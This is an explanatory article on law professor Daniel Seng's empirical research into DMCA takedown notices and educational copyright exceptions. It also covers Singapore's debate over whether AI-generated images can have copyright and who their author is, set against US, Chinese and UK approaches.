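# Daniel Seng on AI-generated works, authorship and copyright law

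## Who is Daniel Seng, and what has he published on AI and copyright?

Daniel Seng, who also publishes as Daniel Kiat Boon Seng, is an associate professor at the National University of Singapore (NUS) who works on information technology law. Much of his research concerns copyright on the internet, where owners now leave a large part of enforcement to software. According to his NUS Law staff profile, *SENG Kiat Boon, Daniel*, he earned first-class degrees at NUS and Oxford and was a partner and head of the technology practice at the Singapore law firm Rajah & Tann. He also assisted Singapore's Court of Appeal as amicus curiae, an independent adviser to the judges, in *Chwee Kin Keong v Digilandmall.com*, the country's leading case on one-sided mistakes in online dealings.

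For his doctorate at Stanford Law School, Seng used machine learning to study the notices that copyright owners send to have material removed from the internet. In machine learning, a computer finds patterns in examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. He has been a consultant to the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, and has written for it on topics including copyright exceptions. In December 2019 he became founding director of NUS's Centre for Technology, Robotics, Artificial Intelligence and the Law (TRAIL). He has since stepped down to direct the law faculty's graduate programmes in intellectual property and technology law, according to TRAIL's *Year in Review 2025* (2025).

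His time in California also shaped his teaching. In July 2024 he told the Chief Justice of New Zealand, who was visiting NUS, that watching Silicon Valley lawyers struggle with the technical side of their clients' business had prompted him to teach technology to law students. TRAIL's *Year in Review 2024* (2024) reports that Seng, whose own copyright research is heavily statistical, agreed with her that lawyers dislike mathematics and added that some apex courts share the discomfort, especially with statistics.

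### Copyright, and where AI meets it

Copyright gives its owner control over the copying of a work. It protects the way an author expresses something, such as the wording of a novel, but leaves the ideas and facts free for everyone to use. Singapore's Copyright Act 2021 uses the term "authorial works" for literary, dramatic, musical and artistic works. Copyright in these works arises without registration if they meet the law's conditions.

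Subsistence is the question of whether copyright exists in something at all, and lawyers settle it before they ask who owns the copyright. An authorial work must be original, meaning that it comes from its author's own intellectual effort and not from copying. Under the human authorship requirement, that author must also be human. The owner can be someone else, because an author may sell the copyright and an employer usually owns the copyright in what an employee writes on the job. But if copyright never subsisted in the thing, there is no copyright to own, and copyright law lets anyone copy it.

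A person infringes copyright by doing, without permission, something the law reserves for the copyright owner. The main example is copying all or a substantial part of a work. Someone who arrives at the same words independently does not infringe, because they have not copied. Rules known as exceptions (or "limitations and exceptions" in international documents) allow some uses without the owner's consent. Many exceptions cover a single activity and set conditions for it. Fair use is open-ended, and a court weighs factors such as the purpose of the use and its effect on the market for the original. Singapore has both kinds of exception.

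Generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or music on request, raises two difficult questions under this scheme. The first is whether copyright subsists in a picture that the system produces from a user's description and, if so, who its author is. The second is whether the developer infringed copyright by copying great numbers of existing works to train the system, or whether an exception covered that copying. The answers are independent, since a lawfully trained system may still produce pictures in which nobody has copyright.

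Simon Chesterman, Seng's colleague at NUS, built a 2024 article around the same two questions, according to its abstract in TRAIL's review. The Singapore Academy of Law divided the subject similarly in February 2026, when it published *Reform of copyright subsistence in light of generative AI* and a companion paper, *Reform of copyright infringement in light of generative AI*. The Ministry of Law then sought views from 26 August to 22 October 2026 through its *Public Consultation on Artificial Intelligence and Singapore’s Intellectual Property Regime*.

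### The takedown research

Seng's longest-running project, which falls outside both questions, is about what happens when machines enforce copyright. It begins with an American statute, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, which shields online service providers from having to pay for their users' infringements if they act on complaints. A copyright owner, or an agent whom Seng calls a "reporter", sends the provider a notice. The notice must identify the work, give the web address of the offending material, and include contact details, a signature, and statements about its accuracy and the sender's authority. The provider has no general duty to look for infringement, but on receiving the notice it removes the material or disables access to it, without a judge reviewing the dispute.

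Seng counted DMCA takedown notices because hardly anyone knew how people used the procedure in practice. His first study, *The State of the Discordant Union* (2014), became the first of three papers in his doctoral thesis, *An empirical study of DMCA takedown notices* (2015). Its main dataset covered 539,558 notices from January 2001 to December 2012, according to Copyright Evidence's catalogue entry, *Seng (2014)*. He found that notices rose from 4,387 in 2009 to 443,911 in 2012, and that the individual removal requests in them rose from 15,274 to more than 54 million. He traced part of the rise to a programme Google opened in April 2011, which let trusted reporters file requests in bulk for automated processing. There were 89 counter-notices, which people can use to contest a removal, in all of 2012.

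In the thesis, Seng also examined how Google decided whether to grant removal requests. He used 55 million requests from 2012 to train a model to reproduce Google's decisions from 20 considerations, including the reporter's identity, the targeted domain and the details of the work. The model was accurate enough to show tendencies, with a precision of 79.8% (the share of its positive predictions that were right) and a recall of 84.0% (the share of true positives that it caught). He found that Google's process largely complied with the DMCA, with some oddities. Google granted requests that did not describe any copyrighted work, mostly ignored errors in web addresses, and was accommodating towards trusted reporters with high rejection rates. Seng attributed the bias towards removal to the statute's design, and he wanted providers to publish reasons for each decision.

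Seng's *Copyrighting Copywrongs* (2021) is the fullest published account of the errors, covering three million notices and more than eighty million complaints served on Google between 2011 and 2015. Nearly all the notices had the required signatures and attestations, which a web form can supply automatically. Errors were more common in the parts that someone had to fill in or check. At least 5.5% of notices lacked a description of the copyrighted work, and at least 9.8% contained empty requests, named the wrong site or gave dead addresses.

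One of his tests used Megaupload, a file-hosting site that US authorities shut down in January 2012. Links to the site no longer worked after that, so a reporter who demanded the removal of one had not checked it. Seng counted 2.74 million such requests across Megaupload and similar defunct sites, about 0.23% of the total. They were avoidable, since eight of the thirty largest reporters in the thesis's 2012 data had sent none.

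These figures are lower bounds, and they measure carelessness. Seng did not test how often the detection software mistook lawful material for infringing material, which is the error that matters most for free expression. Other studies address this error, including one he cites by Jennifer Urban and colleagues. In notices from six months of 2013, they found that 4.2% of requests targeted material that did not match the work in question, and that 28% had features, including possible fair use, that raised doubts about their validity.

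Seng proposed three changes to the DMCA:

- Reporters would vouch for the accuracy of the whole notice under penalty of perjury. The statute attaches that penalty only to their claim to act for the owner.
- They would confirm that each web address works, and record the date on which they checked it.
- Providers could move careless reporters into a "slow lane". His illustration was the worst tenth of reporters by error rate, if their rate also exceeded 5%.

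He conceded that content owners would dislike the slow lane. He also rejected an argument raised in American litigation that a reporter cannot be held responsible for a computer search because a computer cannot form the good-faith belief the DMCA requires. Parties should not escape responsibility, he wrote, "just because they use machines to extend their decision making capabilities". This view concerns responsibility for a machine's mistakes, and it would be a stretch to infer from it any view on the authorship of machine-made pictures.

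### AI in his later writing and talks

Seng continued his work on enforcement in a chapter for Lee, Hilty and Liu (2021), *Artificial intelligence and intellectual property*, a collection from Oxford University Press. "Can the AI genie repulse the forty counterfeit thieves of Alibaba?" deals with AI that detects infringement, including counterfeit goods on online marketplaces. Kasznar Fekete (2023), in *Book Review*, describes him as sympathetic to trade mark owners' needs but critical of the systems' opacity, errors and inconsistency. In another review, Mezei (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property*, reports that Seng closed with a modest proposal to concentrate reform on the indirect liability of intermediaries (the platforms through which others trade or publish) and set up a form of insurance. Other contributors wrote the copyright chapters, with Andres Guadamuz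 and Jyh-An Lee covering machine-made works, and Tianxiang He and Benjamin Sobel covering data analysis and training.

Two working papers followed in the same year. In *Artificial Intelligence and Agents* (2021), Seng and his NUS colleague Tan Cheng Han considered whether software that acts for people should count as a legal agent. They concluded that the issue need not hold up law or technology until someone demonstrates "Strong AI", which usually means a machine with general, human-like intelligence. In October, Seng released *Artificial Intelligence and Information Intermediaries* (2021), on machine learning and the American statutes, including the DMCA, that protect internet intermediaries from liability.

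Seng and Tan's 2023 article "The Metaverse Beyond the Internet" is broader. In the abstract, reprinted in TRAIL's *Year in Review 2023* (2023), they suggest that the metaverse will be a kind of successor state to the internet and will bring significant social change. They expect it to test the law on intellectual property, online wrongs and digital assets. The abstract does not mention AI.

By then, TRAIL reported, Seng's DMCA project had used large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to tag more than 202 million complaints in over 50 languages, with human checks for accuracy. The same review opens with a message signed by Seng and his co-director, David Tan, that directly raises the authorship question. They had made the cover with Stable Diffusion, an image generator, producing more than a thousand images, discarding the bad ones, choosing one and retouching it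 by hand. They asked, without answering, whether this was "enough to make us the joint authors of this work" or whether they shared the copyright with the engine and its programmers.

His talks deal more directly with the copyright disputes around generative AI. On 18 January 2024, Seng briefed a visiting group of Chinese AI entrepreneurs and senior managers from state-owned enterprises at TRAIL on intellectual property protection in the AI era. He also described practical and technical ways to reduce the legal risk from infringement claims. TRAIL published a short paragraph on the session, without specifying what these methods were or whether the claims arose from training, output or both.

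In the last quarter of 2024, Seng lectured at three Chinese universities (Fudan, Shenzhen and South China University of Technology) on the prospects and legal risks of large language models. His main subject was hallucination, the production of false statements that look plausible. He covered its causes, the legal risks of false output, and how much protection disclaimers and waivers offer. He also discussed retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system looks up relevant documents and uses them to answer. This can reduce hallucination, but Seng told his audiences that the tendency to hallucinate is inherent and unavoidable. In February 2025 he spoke about hallucination to a visiting German justice minister, using the example of *Mata v Avianca*, in which a New York court sanctioned two lawyers whose ChatGPT-written briefs cited cases that did not exist. As reported, these talks did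 not touch on copyright.

Seng's recent publications do not fill the gap. Coursalytics' *Daniel Seng* reproduces a list of his publications to 2021, which covers evidence law, quantitative research and copyright exceptions but includes nothing on AI authorship or training. TRAIL's selections of its members' work for 2024 and 2025 include nothing by him, although TRAIL has described such lists as highlights only. Seng did co-write a chapter introducing the relevant technologies in the 2025 second edition of *Law and Technology in Singapore*, according to the Singapore Management University (SMU) publication list of his co-author, Jerrold Soh.

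Seng has written at length about using AI to enforce intellectual property, but he has published no paper devoted to either of the copyright questions that generative AI raises, one about its output and the other about its training. The only thing he has published on output is the unanswered question about the cover. His work on training consists of the January 2024 briefing, if its infringement claims extended to training, and a joint research project on language models and copyright that was still under way at the end of 2024.

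## Can the output of an AI system have copyright, and who is its author?

Seng has not published an answer to the question that he and David Tan asked about their cover. At TRAIL's August 2025 conference, which covered copyright in AI-generated content, he moderated the session on patents, according to NUS Law's *IP and Technology Conference 2025* (2025). Singapore had no authoritative ruling on generated output when the Singapore Academy of Law (2026) published its report on subsistence in February. It does have a relevant rule, which its highest court developed in disputes between publishers years before chatbots could generate pictures.

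### The human authorship requirement

In *Asia Pacific Publishing v Pioneers & Leaders* (2011), the Court of Appeal held that a work cannot be original unless someone can identify its human author. The court reasoned that copyright aims to encourage the creativity of natural persons, meaning human beings as opposed to companies. A company therefore cannot be an author, although it can own copyright.

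The court took its method from Gordon J, the Australian trial judge in *Telstra v Phone Directories* (2010). Under this method, a court starts with the work, looks for its authors, and asks what they did that could count as original. In *Telstra*, the Australian courts found no copyright in the White Pages and Yellow Pages because nobody had done enough original work. Software had put the directories into their published form by fixed rules, to spare the staff the intellectual effort.

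In *Global Yellow Pages v Promedia* (2017), the Court of Appeal held that, to have copyright, a work must be "causally connected with the engagement of the human intellect", by which it meant intellectual effort, creativity, or the exercise of mental labour, skill or judgement. A person must therefore have applied some thought, and that thought must have shaped the expression in the finished work. The work needs no artistic merit or novelty, and the court thought it practically impossible to fix a minimum level of effort in advance. Effort spent on something other than the expression does not count, and the Ministry of Law gives most fact-checking and data entry as examples.

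Several provisions of the Copyright Act 2021 also make sense only if the author is a human being. David Tan (2023), in *Generative AI and Authorship in Copyright Law*, collects them:

- Section 114 normally measures the term of copyright from the author's death, adding 70 years.
- Section 77 requires a "qualified individual", whom it describes as "he or she" and defines by citizenship or residence.
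- Sections 370, 386 and 387 treat moral rights, such as the right to be named as author, as personal rights and provide for what happens to them on death.

All this applies only to authorial works. Sound recordings, films and broadcasts don't need to be original to be protected, because the law protects the investment that goes into making them. An AI-generated song could therefore raise different questions about its tune and lyrics than about its recording.

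### One picture, made twice

Tan gives the example of a user who asks an image generator for a painting of the Merlion, Singapore's half-lion, half-fish emblem, in the style of Picasso. Tan concludes that such a general command would not engage the human intellect enough to make the user an author. The user supplies a subject and a style, which are ideas, and the system supplies the composition and the colours. The result is an authorless work, however attractive or valuable.

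The system's terms of use cannot create copyright for the user. In 2023, OpenAI's terms assigned to users whatever rights the company had in the output. Tan points out that this assignment has an effect only if the output had a human author.

Suppose the same user writes sixty more prompts that fix the Merlion's pose, break its mane into blue and ochre planes and lower the horizon, and she rejects the versions that don't match what she wants. Then she picks one, repaints the tail by hand, and prints the picture in a series with three others. Her claim to copyright varies from one part of the result to another.

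| Part | Could copyright subsist in it? | Who would be the author? |
|---|---|---|
| The wording of her prompts | Possibly, as a literary work separate from the picture | The user |
| The repainted tail | Yes, if her changes are original; this is her strongest claim | The user |
| The selection and arrangement of the series | Yes, if it took real judgement, but this would not cover each picture | The user |
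| Details that she specified and the system rendered | Disputed | The user, if anyone |
| Details that the system filled in unasked | Unlikely, taken alone | Nobody |

The developer of the system has a poor claim to any copyright in the output. Its engineers may have copyright in the source code, but the Academy notes that they did their work before the picture took form. Their connection to the picture is even more remote if another firm has adapted a general-purpose model for the task. In *Nova Productions v Mazooma Games* (2006), an English court did hold that a programmer was the author of the composite frames that a game generated. But a game's programmer decides in advance what can appear on the screen, unlike the developer of a general image generator.

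An AI system cannot be an author because it is not human. The Academy argues that if a company cannot be an author even though it is a legal person, the case for a model is weaker. It also sees a practical difficulty in treating a model as a person who could hold copyright, because it would then be hard to explain why the model could not also infringe copyright, and nobody knows how to sue a model or enforce an order against it.

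Some Singapore scholarship is more open to AI authorship. Saw and Lim, in *The Case For AI Authorship In Copyright Law*, examine whether the law could recognise an AI as the author of works it makes with minimal human input, but accept that such works generally have no copyright today. Cheng Lim Saw (2025), in *Copyright Ownership and Duration of AI-Authored Works*, assumes that Parliament has endorsed AI authorship, which it has not, and asks who would own the copyright and how long it would last. These questions give some idea of how much else in the Act would need to change, since the present term runs from the author's death and so could not be applied to an AI.

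A person cannot be a joint author with the machine either, because every joint author must be human. Seng and Tan used an image generator to make the cover of TRAIL's 2023 review. On the Academy's reasoning, they did not share the copyright in it with the generator, and probably not with its programmers. Their best claim to the copyright would rest on the retouching they described doing by hand.

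### Can prompting make someone an author?

Most of the disagreement is about details that the user specifies and the system renders. Many users never work on the picture by hand, so their claim to authorship depends entirely on these details.

Tan looks for a sufficient causal link between the human input and the final work. He thinks specific prompts might provide that link, but he does not say how specific they must be. He also accepts that the line between an AI-aided work and an autonomous one is unclear.

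The Academy is more confident that prompts can satisfy Singapore's existing test, and considers that Parliament need not legislate. It cites *Express Newspapers v Liverpool Daily Post* (1985), in which an English judge treated a computer that produced grids of letters as a tool, no more an author than a pen is. The Academy concedes that nobody controls a generative model the way a writer controls a pen, since the same prompt can produce a different result each time. Its view finds stronger support in the reasoning of Perram J, one of the appeal judges in *Telstra*. He wrote that the person controlling a program can be the author of its output if that person is directing or fashioning the form the work takes. If the person is not, he compared the program to a plane on autopilot.

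The Academy concludes from this that a user need not prove that each prompt determined each detail. She must show that her thinking shaped the picture's expressive features, most obviously by comparing the prompts with the output. A request for "a cat" describes only an idea, while a request for a photorealistic portrait of a calico-coloured tabby with green eyes on a sunny windowsill describes a good deal of expression. Her claim is stronger if those features appear in the output, and stronger still if she worked through a long series of prompts, each building on the last output. The Academy distinguishes the telephone directories because fixed rules left no room for human judgement there, whereas prompting leaves room for it.

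I would not lean too heavily on Perram J, however.

 

The Singapore court drew on *Telstra* but did not cite his passage, which ends with a warning that a work will not have copyright where a computer performs functions that human authors ordinarily perform. The Academy applies the warning only to the autopilot cases. A court could well decide that these include cases where the system chooses nearly every line and colour.

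The United States Copyright Office, which registers works, reached the opposite conclusion in January 2025, and the Academy responds to it in an annexure. The Office's main concern is how much control the user has over the output. It regards prompts as instructions that convey ideas, which the system then expresses in its own way. To illustrate this, it asked an image generator for a bespectacled cat in a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe. The picture followed only some of the instructions, and the system added details the prompt hadn't specified, including a human hand for the cat. The Office thought that revising the prompt many times only produces more chance results.

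The Academy replies that Singapore's courts ask for a sufficient causal connection and have never expressly required control. It also finds the Office's standard less strict than it first appears. The Office accepts that Jackson Pollock was the author of his splattered paintings despite the element of chance, and says that an author must be able to "constrain or channel" what a program does, which sounds much like Perram J's test. The Office answers that Pollock chose the colours and applied the paint himself, while a prompter leaves the execution to the system.

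The two are closer on unpredictability. The Academy cites September 2025 research from Thinking Machines Lab on how to make a model return the same output for the same prompt. It accepts that this would not satisfy the Office, because the repeated picture would still include details the prompt didn't specify, such as the cat's human hand.

The Academy's other two replies are less convincing. The Office had relied on joint authorship cases, in which a person who gives directions becomes the author only if whoever carries them out does so mechanically. The Academy says these cases cannot apply because a model is not a person and so cannot be a joint author. But the Office was using them to measure how much direction amounts to authorship, and that question arises whether a person or a model does the drawing. On gap-filling, the Academy relies on the High Court's statement in the *Global Yellow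 Pages* litigation that not every part of a work has to be original. That may allow copyright to subsist in the Merlion picture as a whole, but it does not make the user the author of the parts the system invented.

Tianxiang He (2026), in *Three Obstacles to AI-Generated Content Copyrightability*, shares the Office's concern about control and adds that generative AI fits badly with copyright's categories because its output crosses them. The Academy sees no difficulty in a user entering words and getting a picture, provided that the user's thought shaped the picture. His second obstacle is that copyright would give a windfall to people who contributed nothing creative, which would weaken the incentive to create. The third is social. He fears that people will let machines think for them, and that art will become less authentic and less varied.

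These last two objections are strongest against protecting AI output "without distinction", the position He argues against. The Academy does not propose that, and its approach would also deny copyright to the Merlion picture made from a one-line prompt. They disagree about whether the picture made with sixty prompts should have copyright before anyone edits it by hand.

Danny Friedmann argues that the Office asks too much of such a user by expecting a fully formed conception and total control, a standard that painters and photographers often do not have to meet. He adds that ideas become expression once they are detailed enough, which is the best argument for counting a detailed prompt as expression.

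Many disputes may never reach these questions. Singapore has no copyright register, so whether copyright subsists generally comes up only when a defendant in an infringement action contests it. The Academy notes that the Act contains presumptions about subsistence for such actions. According to TRAIL, Tianxiang He told the August 2025 conference that claimants should have to prove their authorship, and that the public should not have to disprove it.

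### The United States, China and the United Kingdom

In *Thaler v Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court upheld the refusal to register a picture that its applicant attributed entirely to an AI system, because the US Copyright Act requires a human author. The ruling left open how much a human must do. The Copyright Office had already considered this for *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic containing images from the generator Midjourney. In 2023 it allowed registration of the text and of the selection and arrangement of the images, but excluded the images themselves. In August 2026 the Ministry of Law still described the Office as refusing to accept prompting alone as enough. The Merlion's owner could expect similar treatment there, with protection for the tail and the arrangement.

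Chinese courts have been more receptive, though not uniformly. In *Li v Liu* (2023), the Beijing Internet Court recognised copyright in an image made with Stable Diffusion because the user's repeated prompting, adjustment of settings and selection reflected aesthetic judgement. In later cases about Midjourney images, He reports, Chinese courts refused protection because there was too little human intellectual input. The sixty prompts would therefore have a better chance in China than in the United States, but the user would need to show what they contributed.

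The United Kingdom has a special rule for computer-generated works, which its 1988 copyright statute defines as works with no human author. The law treats the person who made the "arrangements necessary" for the work as its author. This could protect even the one-line Merlion, although both the user and the developer made necessary arrangements and the statute has no rule for choosing between them. The Academy also finds the provision contradictory, since it presupposes a literary or artistic work, which normally needs a human author. According to the Ministry of Law, the British government had by August 2026 proposed abolishing the rule for authorial works, citing legal contradictions and minimal evidence that anyone used it or that it had much economic effect.

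### Singapore's 2026 consultation

Singapore's review grew out of roundtables that the Academy organised in 2025 with support from the ministry and the Intellectual Property Office of Singapore (IPOS). The resulting public consultation, which closed in October 2026, also covered AI training, infringing output and patents. The Ministry of Law did not propose to relax the requirement that an author be human, but asked how to separate AI-assisted works that deserve copyright from AI-generated content that does not, especially in marginal cases.

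According to the consultation paper, a user might point to choices made before generation, including the system, the number and detail of the prompts, and technical settings such as the seed, a number that fixes the starting point of the random process. The user might also point to selection, arrangement and editing after generation. Picking one of several near-identical pictures may involve little judgement, while reviewing many rounds to get a particular effect may involve more. The Ministry of Law drew these considerations from stakeholders, commentary and foreign guidance, and expressed no view on them.

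Participants in the roundtables described protection as a spectrum. A work that barely qualified would have copyright, but only more substantial copying would infringe it, and other people would have more freedom to borrow whatever the system produced. Some thought this would preserve an advantage for creators who use more traditional methods. This approach would suit the second Merlion, whose tail deserves more protection than its background. Courts would have to work out which features came from the user, probably from whatever prompts and drafts she had kept.

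The Ministry of Law asked which human acts demonstrate creativity, whether there should be principles for judging if those acts suffice, and whether such principles should come from the courts, legislation or non-binding guidance. It also asked whether the answers change when an agentic system, one that carries out many steps by itself, executes the work. That would severely test the Academy's approach, because an agent can write its own prompts, which are then no longer good evidence of what the user was thinking.

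## What do Seng's studies show about how copyright exceptions are written?

Since 2009, Seng has studied how legislatures write copyright exceptions for teachers and students, not AI developers. He did this work for WIPO's Standing Committee on Copyright and Related Rights, where governments have disagreed for years about whether educational exceptions need a treaty.

Seng's *WIPO Study on the Copyright Exceptions for the Benefit of Educational Activities* (2009) covered Asia and Australia. He surveyed the copyright legislation of 32 of the 40 countries WIPO assigned him, and all 32 had some exception for education. In 2016 he extended the survey to all 189 WIPO member states. According to the summary of the final study, WIPO's *Copyright Limitations and Exceptions for Educational Activities*, he reviewed 2,048 pieces of legislation, extracted 1,723 provisions and sorted them into eight categories.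 An update followed in 2017. Seng's *Limitations and Exceptions in Copyright Law for Educational Activities* (April 2019) turned the results into a typology of the choices a legislature has when it writes an exception for education.

### Eight kinds of exception

The last of the eight categories concerns technological locks, which are software or other technology that stops people from opening or copying a work. The counts come from the final 2016 study, and the examples are simplified.

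| Category | Example of what it might allow | Provisions | Member states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private or personal use | A student copies an article for her own study | 332 | 189 |
| Quotation | A thesis includes a passage from a novel | 251 | 183 |
| Educational copying | A teacher photocopies an extract for the class | 379 | 154 |
| Educational publications | A publisher puts short extracts in a school anthology | 149 | 127 |
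| School performances | Pupils stage a play for classmates and parents | 189 | 123 |
| Broadcasts, communications and recordings | A school records a television programme for a lesson | 257 | 135 |
| Compulsory licences | A publisher in a developing country translates a textbook without the owner's consent, for a fee | 77 | 37 |
| Exceptions for technological locks | A college unlocks an e-book to decide whether to buy it | 93 | 49 |

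Seng put the total for the first six categories at 1,553, although the separate counts add up to 1,557. He found that provisions on quotations, educational publications and school performances were similar across countries, while rules on copying and broadcasting varied far more. Thirty-five states had no provision on educational copying, and 54 had none on broadcasts, communications and recordings. These activities may still be legal in those states, because a broader rule elsewhere in the statute could cover them.

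Australia had the most provisions, 32, and Canada, New Zealand and Singapore were also near the top, according to the International Publishers Association's *WIPO diary SCCR 33 day 3 a world of exceptions and limitations*. Seng suggested that the common law tradition these countries share might explain the high counts. A high count doesn't mean a law is generous, because one broadly worded sentence could permit more than all 32 of Australia's provisions.

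The counts also depend on translation and classification. For the 2009 study, Seng relied on English texts and mostly read them literally, which he conceded might not be the most appropriate approach. WIPO's draft of May 2016 reported difficulty getting accurate, current translations. Bannerman (2016), a scholar who commented on that draft, quoted its count for educational anthologies as 94 provisions in 85 states. By October the corresponding category had 149 provisions in 127 states, a rise too fast for new legislation to explain. Seng (2019) showed slides with the same title as the typology at a regional seminar later that April. They give 179 states with private-use provisions, ten fewer than in 2016, even though the number of provisions had grown.

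A larger limit is that Seng counted what statutes provide, but did not measure how courts apply them or what effect they have. Bannerman gave the example of Canada, where many universities had concluded from a 2012 amendment and a Supreme Court decision that year that they could put articles and book chapters in course packs without permission or payment. A lawsuit against York University was challenging that conclusion, and counting provisions could not show whether the universities were right.

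Some provisions may have little practical effect. Developing countries can use the compulsory licences in an appendix to the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, only if they file a declaration and keep renewing it. Thirty-seven states had such licences in their statutes, but only six had renewed their declarations, according to the conclusions of Seng's study reprinted in WIPO's *Limitations and Exceptions for Educational and Research Institutions*. Seng wanted someone to investigate why, and whether the other states had ever used their provisions.

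### What delegates made of the numbers

Both sides of the treaty debate found support in the studies. The International Publishers Association cited 1,553 provisions as evidence that governments were coping well on their own and that an international instrument was therefore redundant. KEI's *SCCR32 Day 4 Strong statement on education by the American University PIJIP* reports that speakers from American University had pointed out at the May 2016 session that many of the exceptions applied to all of an owner's rights and all kinds of works. They argued that schools could benefit from digital technology only if copyright law was flexible enough.

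The publishers' inference is weak, because a country can have few or badly outdated provisions even when the worldwide total is large. But these gaps do not prove that a treaty is needed either, since each country could fill its own.

In November 2016, Iran asked Seng whether countries needed to harmonise their laws. Without answering yes or no, he replied that delegates now had an overview of every jurisdiction and could pick the policies that suited them, as Singapore had done when it copied an Australian model. Iran asked again a year later, this time about an international instrument, and again he did not answer yes or no. Saez (2017), in *Studies Presented At WIPO To Better Understand Limitations To Copyright*, reports that he called Article 10 of the Berne Convention the most important harmonising factor for his purposes. The committee was still discussing exceptions in 2026, according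 to *2026 Interventions to Standing Committee on Copyright and Related Rights* (2026) from STM, an association of scientific publishers.

### Broad rules and detailed rules

Article 10(2) of the Berne Convention lets countries permit the use of works to illustrate teaching, as far as the purpose justifies it and fair practice allows. Some legislatures adopted that wording almost unchanged. Cambodia's rule is even plainer. An author cannot prohibit educational use of a work if nobody seeks financial gain.

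Other legislatures list the permitted acts one at a time. In the 2009 study, Seng found separate rules for examination questions, school plays, anthologies, textbooks, abstracts of scientific articles and the rental of works by schools. He associated this style mainly, though not only, with countries that follow the English legal tradition.

At the April 2019 seminar in Singapore for Asia and the Pacific, Seng said that a few states had general exceptions letting educational institutions use works for teaching and research. WIPO quotes him as saying that "far more" had detailed exceptions for specific aspects of study, teaching and research.

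The choice matters most when technology changes. Seng warned in 2009 that a legislature that lists permitted acts may have to keep amending the list, because teachers will find uses that nobody foresaw. He thought that a residual exception for educational uses that the list leaves out "seems like a good solution". He would base it on the three-step test, an international standard under which an exception may cover only special cases, may not interfere with the usual ways of earning money from a work, and may not do unreasonable harm to the author's legitimate interests.

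Seng observed that open-ended rules such as fair use allow unforeseen and socially useful copying, but also let many individuals make copies that together do serious harm. He suggested that legislatures could ease the problem by presuming a use to be fair when someone copies only a small part of a work or a single article from a periodical.

An exception that looks broad may also contain a narrow condition. In the 2009 study, four of the countries with a general teaching exception limited it to reproduction, and five limited it to face-to-face teaching. Either condition could prevent a school from relying on the exception for an online course.

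### The choices inside an exception

Tonga's photocopying rule for teachers, one of Seng's examples, shows how many decisions go into a single provision. Other countries in his studies decided differently.

| Question | Tonga's photocopying rule | A different answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use the work? | Non-profit educational institutions | Brunei requires only a course of instruction |
| For what purpose? | Face-to-face teaching | Cook Islands: research, private study or other private, non-commercial activity |
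| Which works? | Published articles, short works and short extracts | Vietnam: published works, except computer programs |
| Which acts? | Photocopying and similar copying | Malaysia: including a work in a broadcast, performance, recording or film |
| How much? | What the purpose justifies, on isolated occasions | Nepal: a short part |
| Is payment due? | No, but the exception lapses if a collective licence is available | Singapore in 2019: yes, for some multiple copying, if the owner asked |

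A collective licence comes from an organisation that manages rights for many owners. Under Tonga's rule, owners can in effect block the exception by offering such a licence, if the school knows or should know about the licence. The 2016 study found similar conditions elsewhere, and Seng left the availability and scope of these licences for further investigation.

Small differences in wording can decide whether an exception is useful. Six countries in the 2009 study allowed teachers to use only "a short part" of a work, although the Berne Convention sets no such limit. Seng found it hard to see how a teacher could make meaningful use of a short part of a poem. Some statutes permit copying for scientific research, while others mention only teaching or education. Under the latter, a researcher outside a classroom might have to look for another exception.

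Most of the exceptions for educational copying in the 2016 study required no payment. Countries that did require payment mainly did so for multiple copies. Singapore's Copyright Act, before its replacement in 2021, allowed a school to make multiple copies of a whole journal article if it kept records and paid a fair sum when the owner asked for one. A tribunal could set the amount if the two sides disagreed. For private copying, some countries instead put a levy on recording media and copying equipment.

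Permission to copy a work may not include permission to translate it. In the 2017 update, Seng distinguished three approaches to translation, which Musiza summarises. A statute may expressly allow people to make a translation. It may allow them to use an existing translation without liability to either the translator or the original author. Or it may simply allow "use" of the work. South Africa combined all three approaches.

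The 2019 typology arranges these choices in four columns: the educational activity, the owner's rights it affects, the elements of existing exceptions, and matters for further consideration. Seng offered it as a "recipe" for drafting or revising exceptions, and for drafting licences. The unresolved matters include whether profit-making course providers should benefit, whether licence terms may override an exception, and when an institution should be liable for infringement by others. A later draft instrument before the WIPO committee has separate articles on contracts, technological locks and liability.

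### Online teaching, locks and contracts

The 2016 study found that very few states had written special rules for online distance learning. Existing rules on communicating works to the public might cover it, depending on each country's law. Seng also pointed out that online teaching nearly always involves copying as well as transmission, so a school needs permission for both. In the abstract of a later chapter, *An Empirical Review of the Copyright Limitations and Exceptions for Educational Activities* (2021), Seng concluded that some provisions would need revisiting for digital education and distance learning.

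Technological locks can defeat an exception altogether. A teacher may have every right to copy an extract from an e-book and still break the law by unlocking it. Countries in the 2009 study dealt with this conflict in several ways:

- Australia and Singapore let educational institutions bypass a lock to decide whether to acquire a work.
- China allowed people to bypass locks in order to supply published works over a network to a small number of teachers or researchers.
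- Japan defined protected locks as those that prevent infringement. Seng inferred that a teacher could presumably bypass one for a use that an exception allowed.

Seng noted that a legal right to bypass a lock is of little use to a school that lacks the technical skill to do so. In the conclusions of the 2016 study, he added that some states allowed people to bypass locks for encryption research, security testing and interoperability (making different systems work together). He called these exceptions an interesting trend, because legislatures had developed them with very little guidance from treaties.

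About 60% of states still had none, according to COMMUNIA (2017), an association that promotes the digital public domain, which cited Seng's update. COMMUNIA asked him whether national laws should let people bypass digital locks to exercise their rights under educational exceptions, and what teachers could do where the law forbade it. Saez reports that Seng said in the discussion that many states, particularly outside Europe, let institutions bypass locks without civil or criminal liability. He acknowledged that this was difficult in practice and suggested that copyright owners could provide easier access.

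A representative of the International Publishers Association objected to laws that stop contracts from overriding exceptions, calling them an unfortunate limit on contractual freedom. Seng replied that he understood the problem of online piracy, but that publishers should find ways to give schools access, such as backdoors. He warned that computer scientists might regard backdoors as a security hazard. In Saez's account, Seng did not say whether a publisher should be able to contract out of an exception.

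Neither the eight categories nor the activities in the typology include text and data mining, the copying and analysis of many works by computer. The closest activities in the typology are searching, analysing and summarising works, which it lists as things individual learners do. The studies concern education and predate the generative AI boom.

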